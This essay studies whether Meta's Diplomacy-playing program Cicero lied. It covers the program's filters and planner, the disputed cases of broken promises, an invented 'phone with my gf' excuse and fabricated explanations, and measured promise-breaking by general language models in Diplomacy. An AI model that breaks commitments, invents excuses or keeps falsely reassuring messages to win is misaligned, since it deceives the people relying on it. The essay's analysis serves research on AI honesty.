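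In the fast games, Cicero's messages also matched its plans less closely. To save time, Meta assigned a separate machine to each of the six conversations and another to the orders. A new message from Turkey did not interrupt the machine writing to Austria, so Cicero could send Austria a message based on a slightly outdated plan.

Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its planning. The planner worked out moves only for the current turn, and an imitation model filled in the rest of the intent by predicting what people would probably do next. If Cicero told Austria that it would help against Russia the following year, the planner had not selected that help as the best move, and nothing required it to do so when the year came.

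### Two filters with different aims

The language model sometimes strayed from its intent, so Meta built Cicero to check each candidate message before sending it. The consistency filter estimated how likely Cicero's planned move would seem to someone reading the conversation, with and without the new message. It blocked the message if adding it lowered this probability by more than 0.005. For example, suppose Cicero plans to enter Burgundy, and the conversation so far makes that seem 30 percent likely. A message promising to stay out might lower the estimate to 10 percent, so the filter would block it.

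Meta tuned the filter on 1,013 messages from games with an early version of Cicero. Experts had found that only 20 of them contradicted the intent. The filter caught 65 percent of those 20, or 13, but also blocked 24 percent of the other messages, or about 240. About 19 of every 20 blocked messages were therefore not contradictions. However, a Diplomacy expert who reviewed the results thought much of what the filter removed was poor or empty dialogue anyway.

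Of the about 760 messages that passed, seven, or just under 1 percent, were contradictions. If the final version had done no better, about one message a game would have contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent. This estimate is rough because 20 examples are very few and Cicero had other filters that could catch some of the same errors, including 16 classifiers trained to spot nonsense. Together, those classifiers rejected about half of the candidate messages in league games.

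The filters didn't catch every contradiction. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) shows a test game in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then told Italy it did not like the move. Checking a message against Cicero's current plan doesn't guarantee that the message agrees with what Cicero said earlier.

A second filter protected Cicero's interests. Honestly announcing an attack can ruin it, so this filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's behaviour and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. It compared eight candidate messages. If the best and worst differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discarded the three lowest and picked at random from the rest. Meta set the thresholds so that this would happen about 15 percent of the time.

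Suppose Cicero is about to attack France. If it sends a message that reveals the attack, its expected score is 0.210, because France will defend itself. If it instead asks about France's plans for Italy, its expected score is 0.220. The difference of 0.010 is enough to trigger the filter, which is likely to remove the revealing message. When experts compared blocked and accepted messages and had a preference, they preferred the accepted ones 62 percent of the time.

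The value filter couldn't introduce a lie, since the language model generated every candidate message from Cicero's true plan. By removing candid messages that would have hurt Cicero's position, it would more often have led Cicero to be vague or change the subject. That can still be deceptive by Sobel's definition, because a franker message was available and would have left France's beliefs closer to the truth. If a falsely reassuring message got past the consistency filter, which favoured candour about Cicero's plan, the value filter would tend to keep it, since a reassured victim defends less.

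Goff doubted that Cicero's honesty hurt its play so much. He told Vice that Cicero performed better even when it openly said it was attacking, and that it usually answered direct questions honestly. He gave no figures for either claim.

### How Cicero chose its final move

Cicero's planner did give some weight to the conversation when it chose a move. For each move a, it calculated

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

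and chose the move with the highest total. Here u(a) is the value of the move against the predicted play of the other six, and τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives the move after reading Cicero's conversations. Values are expected final scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one percentage point of the game's total score. The logarithm is the natural one.

Suppose Cicero has told a neighbour that it will hold its position, and it can now hold or attack.

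| | Hold, as the conversation suggests | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final score | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Probability given the dialogue | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.003 × log of the probability | −0.002 | −0.014 |
| Total | 0.298 | 0.306 |

Cicero attacks even though holding is 50 times as likely under the imitation model. The extra penalty for attacking is 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012, which is less than the expected gain of 0.02. A move a thousand times less likely than holding would need a gain of only about 0.021 for Cicero to choose it. The supplement accurately describes Cicero as preferring consistency with the dialogue when several moves have similar values.

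A gain of 0.012 is about a twelfth of an average player's score. In the league this is a modest reward for breaking a promise, though it is larger than the 0.007 difference at which the value filter started to discard messages. Meta made the constant small so that Cicero could depart from typical human play when that play was weak. With a constant of 0.1, well within the range the planner used to model players' behavior, Cicero would have needed an advantage of about 0.39 to attack.

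The planner also restrained Cicero by comparing only 35 candidate moves, chosen mainly for how likely they were given the conversation. This left out some moves that would have looked very strange after what Cicero had said.

However, τ measures how likely people are to make a move, not whether the move keeps a promise. An unusual but honest move receives a heavy penalty, while a betrayal receives almost none if people in Cicero's position often commit it. If the imitation model gave the attack a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.01, the extra penalty would fall to 0.0007, and Cicero would break its word for a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

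### What the training left out

The value network did not take messages as input, so it couldn't distinguish a position that Cicero reached by breaking a promise from the same position reached honestly, if the recent orders were also the same. AlphaZero similarly couldn't detect bribes in chess. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships over the course of a game. A selfish human player has a reason to keep promises, because former victims make bad allies. Cicero could detect a victim's hostility on the next turn, when the imitation model processed the angry messages, but it had little basis for predicting that hostility when it decided whether to attack. The value network might have learned that attacks on neighbours tend to provoke retaliation, but its estimate would have been the same whether or not the attack broke a promise.

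Cicero also had no procedure for withdrawing a promise. A considerate player who had a better offer from Turkey might at least tell Austria that their deal was off. A scheduling model decided when Cicero would write to each player, based on the position and the conversation, but it didn't receive the current intent as input. Meta added rules that made Cicero start a conversation when its initial plan for the turn involved cooperation, but it describes no rule that made Cicero warn a partner when a plan changed.

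The team's public statements fit this design. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* reports that Mike Lewis, who had also worked on the bargaining program that feigned interest in books, said Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab". In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its mind and fail to follow through but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff added that it meant its messages when it sent them and "only ever" lied by accident. These claims are about what Cicero planned when it sent a message, so they don't imply that a partner could rely on it to do what it had said.

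The bargaining program had adjusted its language to raise its own score, but Cicero's reinforcement learning involved no dialogue. Its language model only imitated people, and no part of its training rewarded it for telling the truth or penalised it for breaking a commitment. Goff's statement to Vice that Cicero learned that lies are a poor strategy is therefore also misleading. The researchers may have learned this from watching different versions play.

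Meta's published simulations don't settle whether honesty helped Cicero. A version of Cicero without intents or message filters averaged 35.5 percent against six programs that imitated people, while the standard version averaged 32.0 percent. Against six copies of Cicero, the two versions were almost equal, at 14.5 and 14.3 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the imitation programs responded to how many messages they received and hardly at all to the content, so these games are a poor test of honesty. The evidence that honesty helped Cicero against people is therefore mostly the judgement of the experts who worked on the program.

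Meta required each of Cicero's messages to match its plan at the time of writing. This was a weaker requirement than keeping its word, and easier to build. Meta could have trained or programmed Cicero to keep its word, perhaps by making the planner rule out any move that contradicted an earlier message, much as Kramár and colleagues' Baseline Negotiators ruled out moves that their contracts forbade. But those agents lost to opponents that broke contracts, and because Cicero's promises were free-form, the rule would also have needed a way to decide what Cicero had promised.

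## Whether Cicero lied

Meta built Cicero so that its messages would match its plan when it sent them, but left Cicero free to change the plan afterwards. Critics have accused Cicero of lying, while Meta's researchers say it never did so on purpose. A betrayed player might call several different things a lie, and the dispute is partly about which of them Cicero did.

Suppose Cicero plays France and tells England that it will support the English fleet in the North Sea this turn. If its intent, meaning the orders it plans at that moment, is to attack the fleet, the message contradicts information that the program holds. This is the closest Cicero can come to lying, because its intent functions like a person's knowledge of their own plans. If the planned orders include the support, the message is accurate, but Cicero may still recalculate, change its plan and attack. In both cases, Cicero breaks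 its promise to England. If Cicero planned the attack but talked to England only about Italy, it would be withholding information.

A player who changes plans can also deceive an ally by keeping quiet while the ally still relies on the old promise. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore count an unannounced change of plan as deceptive, even if the speaker never meant to deceive.

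Diplomacy players can mislead each other without making a false statement or a clear promise. In a hypothetical example from an essay on The Diplomatic Pouch, a website for players, England says that it wants to demilitarise the English Channel and won't go there. France answers that it understands, then moves in. France can later say that it only acknowledged what England wanted. According to the essay, the perception of being lied to matters more than the words.

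### The charge and Meta's reply

Park and colleagues made the best-known case against Cicero in *AI Deception*, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They call Cicero "an expert liar". In their view, an honest commitment must be honest when the speaker makes it, and the speaker must then uphold it. They give examples of Cicero failing on both counts:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
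- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.
- Playing Austria, Cicero made a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia, and later attacked.
- After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered, "I am on the phone with my gf."

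Peter Park went further in a press statement, calling Cicero "a master of deception". The New York Post quoted the statement in *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans*.

Meta had not promised that Cicero would always keep its word. Bakhtin and colleagues called it "largely honest and helpful" and acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis of the Cicero team as saying that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, but they leave out what he added: "sometimes it changes its mind..." (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*).

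In the team's Reddit Q&A, Noam Brown wrote through the MetaAI_Official account that Cicero always gave its language model the action it intended to take, but might "strategically withhold details" from a player it was going to attack. A colleague who signed as JG said that Cicero checked its messages against its intended action and filtered out "the most egregious cases" of mismatch. According to Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, early versions were outright deceptive, so the researchers added filters.

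Both sides accept that Cicero broke agreements and sometimes contradicted its own plans, but they disagree about whether it did so strategically. Park and colleagues say that it planned deceptions in advance, while the Cicero team says that any lies were accidents. The program's design makes some of these explanations much more likely than others.

### The girlfriend and the attack on Russia

The girlfriend message is the most obvious falsehood of the four and the easiest to explain. Cicero's language model had learned to imitate people, who often explain why they were away. According to the supplement to Meta's paper, the model was prone to making things up about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. People in the training data often discussed these subjects, and Cicero had no facts about them. Meta blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in such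 messages, such as "timezone" and "internet". This filter removed 10 messages from a sample of 1,330 unfiltered ones.

The list evidently didn't cover the excuse about a phone call with a girlfriend. Cicero's consistency filter didn't catch it either, because the filter only checked whether a message made the planned orders seem less likely, and a phone call has no bearing on where an army will go.

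Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making it seem human and therefore more trustworthy. It may have, but that is probably not why Cicero sent it. The program had no record that a technical fault had taken it offline, so it had no true account to hide. The message still fits Park and colleagues' behavioural definition of deception if Cicero regularly invented such things, because they count imitating text as an outcome other than the truth. It isn't a lie in the stricter sense of saying what one believes to be false.

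The attack on Russia broke a promise, probably because Cicero replanned. Its planner gave only a small penalty to orders that didn't fit the conversation, so a modest gain was enough to outweigh it. The agreement may also have dropped out of Cicero's input. A team member who signed as ED explained on MetaAI_Official that Cicero's dialogue models and the models that predicted moves from dialogue could process only a limited amount of text, typically the last few turns of conversation. An older promise no longer affected Cicero's messages or orders unless someone mentioned it again.

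When Russia asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero replied that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to make some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. This could be true, since the planner predicts what other players will do. But the language model didn't receive the planner's earlier predictions, so it couldn't look up the reason for the attack and instead wrote the sort of reason a person might give. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions, and note in the supplement that the model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complicated orders.

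Vice reported that a Meta video presented Cicero's apologies and explanations as a way to maintain good relations with the players it attacked. If so, these messages worked by seeming to report Cicero's reasons. The language model had no access to those reasons, so even a correct explanation would have been correct by luck. This is arguably a bigger problem for Meta's claim of honesty than the attack itself, which may have followed from a real change of plan.

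### The demilitarised zone

Cicero's agreement with England about a demilitarised zone probably failed in a similar way, though here the plan may not even have changed. Players usually mean such an agreement to last for several turns, but Cicero's planner worked out orders only for the current one. If those orders moved its units into position elsewhere, a promise to stay out of the zone would be consistent with them and would pass the consistency filter, even if the best use of those units next turn was to invade England.

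Cicero's proposal to Germany has an equally simple explanation. When Cicero wrote to another player, it looked for the plausible orders by that player that would be best for Cicero. For England, those might be orders to pull units back, which would make a demilitarised zone a natural agreement. For Germany, they might be orders to attack England. Cicero could therefore make friendly arrangements with one player and encourage others to attack that player without any part of the program planning a betrayal.

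### The North Sea promise

Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea messages, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing with Germany on the attack. This would be a good argument about a person, but it is less certain that Cicero still planned the attack when it wrote to England.

Cicero could have replanned between messages, but for all of them to be sincere, it must have planned to attack England, switched to defending it, and then switched back. This is possible if the two sets of orders were worth nearly the same. The planner was slightly biased toward orders that fitted Cicero's conversations, so a friendly exchange with England could have changed the plan to defending, and a message from Germany could have changed it back. The planner also relied on random sampling, so two runs on the same position could produce different orders.

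Cicero may not even have had a single plan to change. According to the supplement, the separate machines that handled its conversations in the league "operated wholly independently". If each ran its own planner, as this suggests, the one writing to Germany could have been planning an attack while the one writing to England was planning to help. Each message would have matched the plan of the machine that sent it, but Cicero as a whole would have made incompatible commitments to two players.

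The promise may instead have contradicted Cicero's plan. The consistency filter missed some contradictions, and hostile plans were a known cause of them. Other parts of Cicero could then have made the error worse. If Cicero was planning an attack, the English orders that suited it best would have left the North Sea poorly defended. A language model writing a message to fit those orders might well offer protection, since a player who feels safe sends units elsewhere. The value filter, which removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, would have been more likely to keep this reassurance than a franker message.

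On this last account, which is the worst for Meta, Cicero sent a false promise partly because it made the attack more likely to succeed. Park and colleagues go further and allege that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance, but its planner chose orders for a single turn and didn't plan conversations.

Cicero's final message to Germany looks more incriminating because it also mentioned that England believed it had French support. But it shows only that the language model kept track of the conversation with England, not that the earlier promise was meant to create the false belief. The model could read all of Cicero's recent conversations when it wrote to anyone, so it could describe what England had been led to think, and people who are about to betray someone often say this sort of thing to their accomplices.

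The intent behind the promise would mostly settle whether Cicero lied. All orders in Diplomacy take effect at once, so France could not wait to see whether anyone invaded before helping England. If the promise was about the current turn, France had to order the support in advance, and the intent behind a sincere promise would have included that order. If the intent contained an attack on the North Sea, or support for a German one, the promise was false when Cicero sent it. If the promise was about a later turn, Cicero had no real plan behind it, because it only guessed at later orders by imitating people.

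The scores of the candidate messages would also help by showing whether the value filter had discarded more candid messages and kept the promise. This matters for Shkolnikov's proposed test of whether a system favours misleading behaviour more when it is advantageous.

Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, which show messages and orders but not the plan behind each message. Outsiders can partly answer the question. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a copy of the published code, includes instructions for downloading the trained models and records of Cicero's games, though the records contain only the conversations that players agreed to release. Researchers could give Cicero the same position and messages, run the planner many times, and count how often it plans to support England. If it almost never does, the promise was probably false when Cicero sent it.

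Without that evidence, a contradiction that got past the filter seems more likely than two well-timed changes of plan. If Cicero produced about one contradiction a game, as Meta's test implies, there would have been dozens in the league games. Some would look like treachery to anyone searching the transcripts for it.

### How often Cicero broke its word

Striking examples can't show how common such messages were. Jonathan May, a co-author of Wongkamjan's, put the question in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) as "How much deception is the AI model doing?" He and his colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike Meta, they told the players beforehand that they would face a computer. The players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as a suspected lie or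 not.

To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into Diplomacy orders. The program flagged a message if the sender promised an order, or agreed to one that someone else proposed, and then didn't give it.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
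| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke their word to each other. But the detector was not very accurate. Only about half of the messages it flagged were really broken commitments (precision 0.51), and it missed about 29 percent of the real ones (recall 0.71). If both figures apply to Cicero's messages to humans, the 53 flags correspond to about 38 real cases, or 0.55 percent.

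The comparison with people is valid if the detector was equally accurate for both. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report its accuracy separately for each, and Cicero's messages were more businesslike than human ones, which may have made them easier to translate. If two thirds of the flags against Cicero were correct but only one third of those against humans were, the two rates would be about the same.

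Cicero also looks better when flags are counted per message, because each copy sent about 205 messages a game, compared with 107 for each human. The number of flags per game was nearly the same, at 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human. The per-game figures are probably more useful than the rate per message to a player who wants to know how likely an ally is to let them down.

The detector would also have missed most of what Park and colleagues object to. It looked for specific orders and checked only one message back, so it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance. It would probably have missed the demilitarised zone and the agreement with Russia, and it couldn't have caught the invented girlfriend. Their examples are therefore compatible with a low rate of broken commitments. The evidence still counts against the claim that Cicero was unusually treacherous, because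 the detector had the same limits when applied to humans.

### Why players suspected Cicero

Players suspected that 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other humans. This is weak evidence that Cicero was dishonest in ways the detector missed, because the same players were very bad at recognising each other's lies. Of the 162 messages from each other that they suspected, only five were among the 45 that the senders said were lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have found about three.

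Players' suspicions of Cicero are weak evidence that it lied. The players knew that a computer was playing, and by the end of a game they could identify it fairly reliably. They may have distrusted it for that reason, or because it contradicted itself in ways that looked like lying. Andrew Goff of Meta's team told Vice that Cicero had learned not to volunteer information, which players may also have taken as a sign of bad faith.

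The same research group has since built a system to help people spot deceptive offers. It uses Cicero's value function to estimate whether a proposal is too good to be true. This uses Cicero's skill at judging positions and doesn't depend on whether Cicero was honest.

### Whether Cicero's words helped it win

Park told the press that Cicero got ahead by lying. He wrote in his survey that repeated deception helped it win the North Sea game, in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Other evidence suggests that Cicero's messages, honest or not, contributed little to its victories.

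Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. Depending on the game, the three talked normally, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Sending only messages about moves worked best, but it added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

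Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so this test doesn't show that talking was useless in the league. Removing dialogue completely also had a larger effect in Meta's own simulations. According to the supplement, a version that sent no messages and ignored those it received averaged 10.5 percent against six normal copies, while a normal copy in the same seat averaged 14.3 percent.

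Results with people support the same conclusion as the test between copies. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players for their planned orders before each round of negotiation, so they could see when a suggestion had changed those plans. Humans succeeded in 21.1 percent of their attempts to persuade each other, and Cicero in 10.9 percent of its attempts to persuade humans. A copy of Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, although copies filled only 59 percent of the seats. A false promise can win territory only if it affects what the victim does, and Cicero's messages had relatively little influence, so it probably won most of its games by choosing better orders.

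### Whether playing to win defeated the honesty training

Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can unexpectedly learn to deceive even when their makers try to build honest ones. On this reading, the aim of winning undermined Cicero's honesty measures. This reading has some support. Brown wrote on MetaAI_Official that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", and this aim affected which orders it gave, which orders it encouraged others to give, and which of its messages the value filter removed.

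"Learn to deceive" describes Cicero poorly, because its reinforcement learning involved no dialogue and so gave it no opportunity to discover that false promises work. The bargaining program that feigned interest in books is a better example of this worry, because its training rewarded it for the results of what it said.

A second reading fits the evidence better: Meta aimed its measures at something narrower than honesty. They covered whether a message matched the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote the message. They did little for agreements about later turns, explanations of past moves, or facts about the world outside the game, and they didn't make Cicero warn anyone when its plan changed. Three of the four disputed cases fall into these gaps. With the North Sea promise, the measures may have failed even at their narrower aim, but Meta knew that some contradictions would get through.

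One might object that this reading lets Meta off too lightly. Suppose a builder gives every customer a start date and means it each time, but every morning he goes to whichever job pays best and never calls the other customers. After a few weeks he must know that his dates are worthless, and from then on he misleads his customers by giving them, even if he is sincere each time.

The objection is right about the builder, but Cicero lacked the knowledge that makes the builder dishonest. It kept no record of how often it carried out its promises and could not have used one. Its designers, however, could have found out. Bakhtin and colleagues report how often Cicero's messages matched its plans, but not how often it kept its promises, which matters most to a reader judging whether it was largely honest, as they described it. The complaint is therefore stronger against Meta's description of Cicero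 than against Cicero itself.

The two readings also suggest different remedies. If the honesty measures were too narrow, Meta could have widened them to cover keeping promises and withdrawing them. If the underlying problem was the pressure to win, wider measures might only have changed the form of the problem, for example by leading Cicero to give vague assurances that no rule could treat as promises. A good test would be to penalize broken promises and watch how Cicero's language changed.

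### Whether the rules of Diplomacy excuse it

A third reading is that none of this matters morally, because Diplomacy allows players to lie and everyone playing knows that agreements aren't binding. A decent person can promise to leave Burgundy alone, then invade it, and remain friends with the victim. Even the usual advice against lying is largely strategic. The team wrote on MetaAI_Official that the best players rarely lie because lying destroys the trust they have built.

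Diplomacy permits false statements, so Cicero's broken promises are not good evidence of bad character or of missing moral concepts. A player with a full understanding of promising might have given the same orders. This doesn't support Meta's claim about Cicero's honesty, though, because a permitted statement can still be false.

The excuse also covers only what players had agreed to, and Cicero's league opponents had not knowingly agreed to play against a machine. According to the supplement, Meta kept this from them during the games because the researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected players to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. After the league games, Meta told all the players and asked their permission before publishing their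 conversations.

These are reasonable grounds for a blind test, but they also show that the information mattered to the players. In the later games, where players knew what Cicero was, people marked 273 of their 5,151 messages to it as lies (5.3 percent), compared with 2.0 percent of their messages to each other. Some of Cicero's opponents in the league would presumably have negotiated differently if they had known.

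A player who accepts that any of six opponents in the league may break a promise has little reason to complain that the one who did was a program. The girlfriend message is different because it was about the world outside the game, where the rules of Diplomacy don't permit lying. It also reinforced the player's false belief that they were talking to a person, which Meta's experiment relied on. The program had no concept of the boundary between the game and the rest of life, so it was up to Meta to respect that boundary.

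## How general language models behave in the same games

Unlike Cicero, a general language model can explain the boundary between a game and the rest of life, and discuss when a promise is binding. If moral concepts affect how a system plays, a general model should treat its promises differently from how Cicero does. Researchers can now test this, because general models can play Diplomacy, poker and hidden-role games from written descriptions.

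### Diplomacy without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a framework that lets any language model play the full game. Each turn, the software converts the board into text that lists the model's units, nearby enemies and every legal order. The model also keeps a private diary and rates its relations with each rival, from enemy to ally. Unlike Cicero, this system has no separate planner. The same model writes the diary, messages and orders, and no filter checks that they agree.

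Duffy and colleagues describe an evaluation of 16 models and publish benchmark scores for 12. Each benchmarked model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and games ended by 1925. The scores imply that a model earned 25 points for surviving to the end, one for each supply centre, and one for each year it won early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of the Chinese model Kimi-K2 with 40.6. The weakest, Gemma-3-12b, scored 29.4, so it typically finished with only four or five centres. Even strong models made basic mistakes, and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of orders. None of the models faced people or Cicero, so the scores don't show whether any plays as well as Cicero did.

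Talking may have made o3 play worse. When Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). In games with messages, o3 had stayed on good terms with its rivals even as its army grew, and the researchers suggest that this made it reluctant to take territory from allies. If so, o3's commitments lowered its score. But Kimi-K2 may have gained from talking, and the researchers don't report whether the two leads differ by more than chance.

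### Which promises the models broke

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises four models made in eight games each, with two copies of GPT-4o as judges. One judge picked out the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. The other compared each promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France acted against it, directly or indirectly, or failed to carry it out. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models broke.

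| Model | Non-aggression | Non-interference | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Overall, the models broke between 35 percent (Gemini) and 51 percent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Cicero's rate of under 1 percent isn't comparable, because it is a share of all messages, including those that promised nothing.

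Duffy and colleagues think the pattern suggests that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise, since they kept the promises that limited them least. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern, because France can keep a promise of non-interference by doing nothing, but must give the right order to the right unit to support an ally. The researchers also note that models rarely order support and often get the order wrong when they do.

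Incompetence is a weaker explanation for broken non-aggression promises, because a model usually has to attack to break one. Kimi-K2 broke about half of these promises and Gemini about a fifth. Kimi-K2 also made more promises to attack jointly, which all four models tended to break, but this explains little of the gap. With the same mix of promises as Gemini, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises overall, compared with its actual 51 percent.

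The judges' accuracy is uncertain. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges agreed with each other 84 percent of the time, but copies of one model can make the same mistakes. The measure also can't separate lies from changes of plan, because it didn't use the diaries, which might have shown what France was planning.

Prompts had a large effect on how the models played. With a basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time. Duffy and colleagues then wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. In the last, they told the model that its units were conquistadors and that holding never wins, and the share of hold orders fell to 24 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the last prompt, compared with three out of ten before. Some of the improvement may have come from added examples of how to write support orders. The researchers measured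 orders and not promises, so the experiment doesn't show whether aggressive prompts make models less honest.

### Sounding like a human negotiator

Human Diplomacy players build trust partly through how they write. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and reassuring. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by rapport (0.20). The tactics may not have caused the gains, since players with willing allies also have more to talk about.

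The researchers then took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write the next reply. The largest, Magistral, came closest to the human mix of tactics, and a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from it. All three offered reassurance and shared personal thoughts less often than humans did. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players made all three more human-like.

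None of the eight labels depends on whether a message is true. "You're safe with me" counts as reassurance even if the player who writes it has an army ready to attack. The study therefore doesn't measure whether people or models were more honest. It does show that training can make a model sound like a trustworthy ally without making it trustworthy.

### Cooperation that costs something

Simple economic games test behavior more directly, because the payoffs are known. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one set of payoffs, both players get 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator 10.

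A self-interested player who moves second should always defect. When the first player had cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated in return 90 percent of the time, giving up 45 points to do so. People in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs cooperated in return 15 percent of the time.

GPT-4o also cooperated in 94 percent of cases when it moved first, compared with 18 percent for people. This could be self-interested if it expected its partner to reciprocate. Asked for its expectations, it gave a 63 percent chance that a partner would return cooperation and a 32 percent chance that a partner would cooperate after a defection. On those figures, the two choices are worth

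cooperate: 0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10 ≈ 32

defect: 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39

Across six sets of payoffs, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time as first mover, compared with 30 percent for people. It would have done better by defecting, according to its own estimates. People cooperated more when the payoffs for cooperating were higher, but GPT-4o's rate hardly changed.

Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was following a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", rather than reasoning about what would happen if everyone acted as it did. A fixed rule can still be a moral one, since a principled person also returns a favour even at a loss. GPT-4o also almost never cooperated with a partner who had just defected, so its rule was not unconditional. But the games don't include borderline cases, such as a partner who cooperated by accident, so they can't distinguish a concept of fairness from a habit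 of being agreeable. GPT-4o was also playing for hypothetical points.

Given the same tasks, however, OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated and came close to maximising their own payoffs. The exception was when they divided a sum of money. They accepted offers there, but refusing would have lost them points. They probably had a concept of fairness, so having the concept can't by itself explain why GPT-4o cooperated. Something else in how OpenAI trained the models probably made the difference.

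GPT-4o still cooperated a great deal when the researchers' prompt described it as purely self-interested. Further training on a small set of worked examples did change its choices, and how they changed depended on whether the examples came from a selfish or a moral calculation.

### Skill compared with the specialised programs

Poker gives the clearest comparison of skill. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each language model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program that learned by self-play. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) later tested newer models against the same program, with and without guidance written by expert players for each type of situation. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used earlier for Libratus and Pluribus.

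| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| A program that never bets and folds to every bet | −646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Slumbot, a specialised program that won a 2018 computer championship | −194 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert guidance | −80 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | −57 |

In poker, GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding whenever it faced a bet. Three years later, the best models did about as well as Slumbot when unaided and better when given help, but they still lost clearly to the strongest specialised program. These results date from March and May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6, and neither paper includes a match against Libratus or Pluribus.

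The scores probably overstate how well the models play. GTO Wizard AI plays close to an equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it doesn't exploit predictable play. GPT-5.3 was very predictable. Facing an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and never as a bluff, so an observant opponent could fold almost all hands except the very best. Models also misread their cards, which GPT-5.3 did about 2 percent of the time.

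Li, Wang and Huang point out that the same models can explain pot odds and bluffing fluently. They think the models struggle to choose which principle should decide a particular hand, and the fact that the models play better with guidance supports this. If a model can explain bluffing but not bluff well, its ability to explain honesty is also weak evidence that it will act honestly.

General models are also behind in StarCraft, although the comparison is looser. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), models have an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War for them. Brood War is an older game than the one AlphaStar learned. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

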